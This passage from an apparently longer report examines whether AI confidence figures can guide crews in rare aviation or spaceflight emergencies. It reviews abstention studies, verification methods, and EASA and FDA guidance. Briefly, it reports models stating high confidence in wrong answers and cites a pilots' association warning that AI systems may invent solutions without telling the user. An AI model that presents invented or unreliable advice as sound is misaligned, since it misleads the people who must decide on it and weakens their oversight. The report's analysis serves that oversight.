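Without a low figure, the chance is 76%. A low figure lowers the estimate by 42 points, while its absence raises it by only 6. This works only if the model states low figures more often when it is wrong than when it is right, which requires some discrimination but not calibration.

One result from the study of radiology explanations for patients fits this pattern. About 8% of the answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated below 8 out of 10 contained a serious error, compared with 0.4% of the rest. A low rating was a strong warning, but most low-rated answers had no serious error, and most serious errors were in higher-rated answers.

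Many models almost never give such a warning, including GPT-4o mini in the same study and the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues examined before confidence training.

Tests of *abstention*, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person, support the same conclusion. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer outright, because the answer is unknown or the question leaves out something essential or rests on a false premise. Among the 20 models they tested, larger ones did little better. Training models to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem. Those models are more than a year old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

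*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found similar failures on medical multiple-choice questions. Even highly accurate models often answered when they should have abstained. Giving them an explicit option to abstain helped more than using a larger model or more elaborate prompts. An onboard system could easily include that option, but what works on exam questions may not work when nobody has thought of the missing fact.

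These tests count refusals, not stated percentages. The two are probably connected, since Kumaran found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. But on Nazzal's undecidable cases, GPT-4.1 nano always reported that it needed more information, yet favoured one diagnosis with well over 50% confidence. At least with that small model and invented patients, an officer who asked "What else do you need to know?" would have had a clearer warning than one who asked for a percentage.

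So far, the evidence supports only half of the asymmetry. A low figure or a refusal is a good reason to check the advice, but models give these signals too rarely for their absence to mean much. *AviationLMM* (2026), a research agenda for AI in civil aviation, calls for "reject options" that pass doubtful cases to a human, and for measuring false alarms under time pressure. False alarms matter because a crew that rejects correct advice after a low figure loses $B$, so the sensible response to a warning is to check the advice rather than do the opposite.

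### The case against showing a number

A precise figure can invite more trust than its checking supports. In the experiment on predicting incomes, people who saw the AI's confidence followed fewer of its low-confidence errors but more of its high-confidence ones. Take the illustrative rates worked out from that experiment: 71% and 92%, against 80% for both without a figure. When a share $h$ of the errors has high confidence, showing the figure reduces the number of errors that people follow only if

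$$0.92h + 0.71(1-h) < 0.80$$

This requires $h$ to be below about 43%. On hard or unfamiliar cases, where models often state high confidence in wrong answers, $h$ could easily be larger. People who saw the figure also accepted more of the right predictions, a benefit the calculation leaves out. That benefit shrinks when few predictions are right.

Supporters of showing the number can reply that without it, the crew will judge the advice by other signs, such as the length of the explanation, which misled people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Even a poor number might be a better guide than length. If designers remove the number, they should probably shorten the explanation too.

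Another option is to show the number with its record, such as "95%, never checked on this kind of fault". This would be honest, but none of the experiments described here tested whether people trust a number less when it comes with such a warning. General scepticism may not be enough, since even physicians who distrusted the AI followed its labels in one of the invented-drug experiments.

Designers could also hide high confidence figures and display only the warnings. Crew members who had seen warnings before would probably come to read a blank space as approval, although in the example above the absence of a warning raised the chance of being right only from 70% to 76%. Trainers could explain this to them. This display still seems the best fit for a rare emergency, because it relies on the warnings, which have some evidence behind them, and does not show an unchecked "95%" to someone under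 pressure.

### Checks that do not need a calibrated number

A crew can often avoid the question of calibration by making the decision depend on something else.

**Testing first.** Suppose a test would always expose a wrong diagnosis and never reject a right one, and running it means a loss of $t$. Testing first and acting only if the diagnosis passes gains $pB - t$ on average. This is better than acting at once if $t$ is less than $(1-p)C$, and better than not acting if $t$ is less than $pB$. If $C$ is nine times $B$ and the true probability that the diagnosis is right is anywhere from 70% to 97%, both conditions hold when $t$ is less than $0.27B$. The officer should then run the test, even without knowing where in that range the probability lies.

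Real tests are imperfect. Take a scan that rejects 80% of wrong diagnoses but also 10% of right ones.

| True figure before the test | After passing | After failing |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 23% |
| 95% | 99% | 70% |
| 97% | 99% | 80% |

With a threshold of 90%, the officer should operate if the diagnosis passes and not if it fails, across the whole range, so the uncertainty about the stated 95% no longer affects the decision. The decision now depends on the accuracy of the scan, which doctors may have measured on thousands of patients, though not in weightlessness. The scan also has to provide new evidence. If the model based its diagnosis on an ultrasound image, looking at the same image again would expose few of the model's errors.

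A written procedure can expose wrong advice without a confidence figure. The aircraft's handbook would have shown that Claude's advice about the flaps in the MIT trial was wrong, and it would also have revealed the cowl-flap error in the simulated cockpit. Software could display the right page beside the advice. Similarly, EASA (2026), the European aviation safety agency, says that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. The tool does need qualification if they rely on its outputs without that verification.

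Checking a model's advice against a procedure catches wrong steps more easily than a wrong diagnosis. If the model mistakes an electrical fire for an engine fire, its steps may still match the engine-fire checklist. A new kind of emergency may have no checklist.

**Reversible steps.** Instead of operating at once, an officer might start antibiotics and examine the patient again in a few hours. Suppose this achieves half the benefit of an operation when the diagnosis is right, and does harm equal to $B$ when it is wrong. The threshold is $1/(0.5+1)$, or 67%, which is below the whole range. If the true figure were 97%, operating at once would have a higher expected benefit ($0.70B$ against about $0.46B$), so the officer gives up some benefit for protection against a large loss. The step also has to be reversible in practice. A course of antibiotics uses up drugs that the crew cannot replace,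 and a delay during an engine fire could be fatal.

**An independent second source.** If a physician on Earth would agree with 80% of right diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones, the physician's agreement would raise a diagnosis's chance of being right from 70% to 90%. A second language model that had learned from the same textbooks might also agree with 80% of right diagnoses but with half of the wrong ones, and its agreement would raise the chance only to 79%. The second opinion will be more independent if the officer sends the findings without the first model's answer. A test that measures something different, such as a blood test, may be more independent than another reader of the same notes.

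All four methods take time or equipment, so they are least available in the fastest emergencies. They also rely on someone having tested the scan or written the procedure, but people can often do that work on ordinary patients or ordinary flights, without waiting for a rare emergency.

### What the European aviation agency asks

EASA has no binding rules yet for the confidence figures of AI systems in aviation. Its most detailed guidance is Issue 02 of a concept paper, from March 2024, for companies that will seek approval for systems that assist or work with people. One of the paper's examples is an assistant that suggests where to divert a flight. EASA presents the following objectives as a first set, not definitive guidance.

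| Objective | What the company should provide |
|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the output, "based on actual measurements or on quantification of the level of uncertainty" |
| EXP-05 | Monitoring of whether the inputs are within the conditions for which the company guarantees performance |
| EXP-07 | Monitoring of whether outputs are "within the specified operational level of confidence" |
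| EXP-08 | Recording of what the monitoring finds |
| EXP-12 | Explanations that let the user assess whether a decision or action is appropriate |
| EXP-18 | Training and instructions on how to handle the results of the monitoring |
| EXP-19 | Information about unsafe operating conditions, in time for the user to correct them |

A natural reading of EXP-04 is that a company could not display a language model's reply when asked how sure it is, unless somebody had first compared such replies with outcomes. But none of these objectives specifies how closely the displayed confidence has to match accuracy.

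Under EXP-05, the objective most directly relevant to a rare emergency, the system should detect when it has left the conditions its developers tested. This is fairly simple for a sensor reading with a known range but much harder for a typed description of a fault, which may use ordinary words for something that has never happened before. Issue 02 covers only machine learning, including deep learning. EASA places generative AI based on large language models in a hybrid category for later issues, so the objectives show what the agency is likely to want from such an assistant, not what it already requires.

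EASA's guidance on timing creates a difficulty for EXP-12. EASA recommends concise explanations when time is short and says that in time-critical situations the explanation can come after the decision. A pilot in a fast-moving emergency might then see only the system's advice and a confidence figure, with no explanation to help judge either.

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07. The proposal's page says they respond to the European Union's AI Act and set general standards for all of aviation. EASA told the training magazine Halldale, for its article *Navigating the Runway*, that the rules address uncertainty in outcomes and behaviour on data outside the intended domain. Companies would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep traceable records. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which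 represents pilots, warns that AI systems at the limits of their domain may invent solutions without telling the user. A confidence display would alert the user to this only if the figure fell when the system was inventing.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026 and that it was still awaiting EASA's responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation. EASA also released a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds other AI techniques and systems that can operate with no person present (EASA, 2026).

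Companies are already building AI decision aids for the cockpit. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in an EASA competition. Kairós Aeroespacial designed it to help crews compare options and identify uncertainty, and says that the pilot remains the decision-maker and can trace the software's reasoning. Ryan's article gives no figures on how well the software identifies uncertainty.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in its Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Parliament updated this timeline in October 2026.

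### What the US regulator asks of clinical software

In the United States, the first legal issue is whether software that advises clinicians counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, and issued a further version on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but it interprets a law that exempts software only if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets them out:

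1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

A model that read typed findings could meet the first criterion, but one that analysed the ultrasound image itself would not. Under the guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for programs that suggest diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a clinician to review. Urgency can change the result. Software that predicts a patient's general risk of a cardiovascular event can qualify, but software that predicts one in the next 24 hours remains a device under FDA oversight.

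The 2026 revision addresses time-critical decisions under the fourth criterion instead of the third. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach is unchanged and that it is still unclear which decisions count as time-critical. An analysis in the National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how automated the software is, and that the guidance still seems to apply the old reading of the third criterion in at least one place.

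The reasoning behind the fourth criterion is that a clinician in a hurry has no time to examine the basis for the advice. CITI Program, a provider of research training, notes that the FDA also warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, especially in urgent settings. Software that counts as a device can still be sold, but its developer has to meet the FDA's device requirements. Evidence gathered before use is therefore most important in rare emergencies, where it is hardest to collect.

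According to CITI Program, the FDA recommends that software or its labelling describe the data behind the system, the results of clinical validation, known limitations, and any missing or unusual inputs for the patient. Even without a calibrated confidence score, an onboard assistant that suggests "acute appendicitis" could show that it had no white-cell count and that its validation data included no patients in weightlessness.
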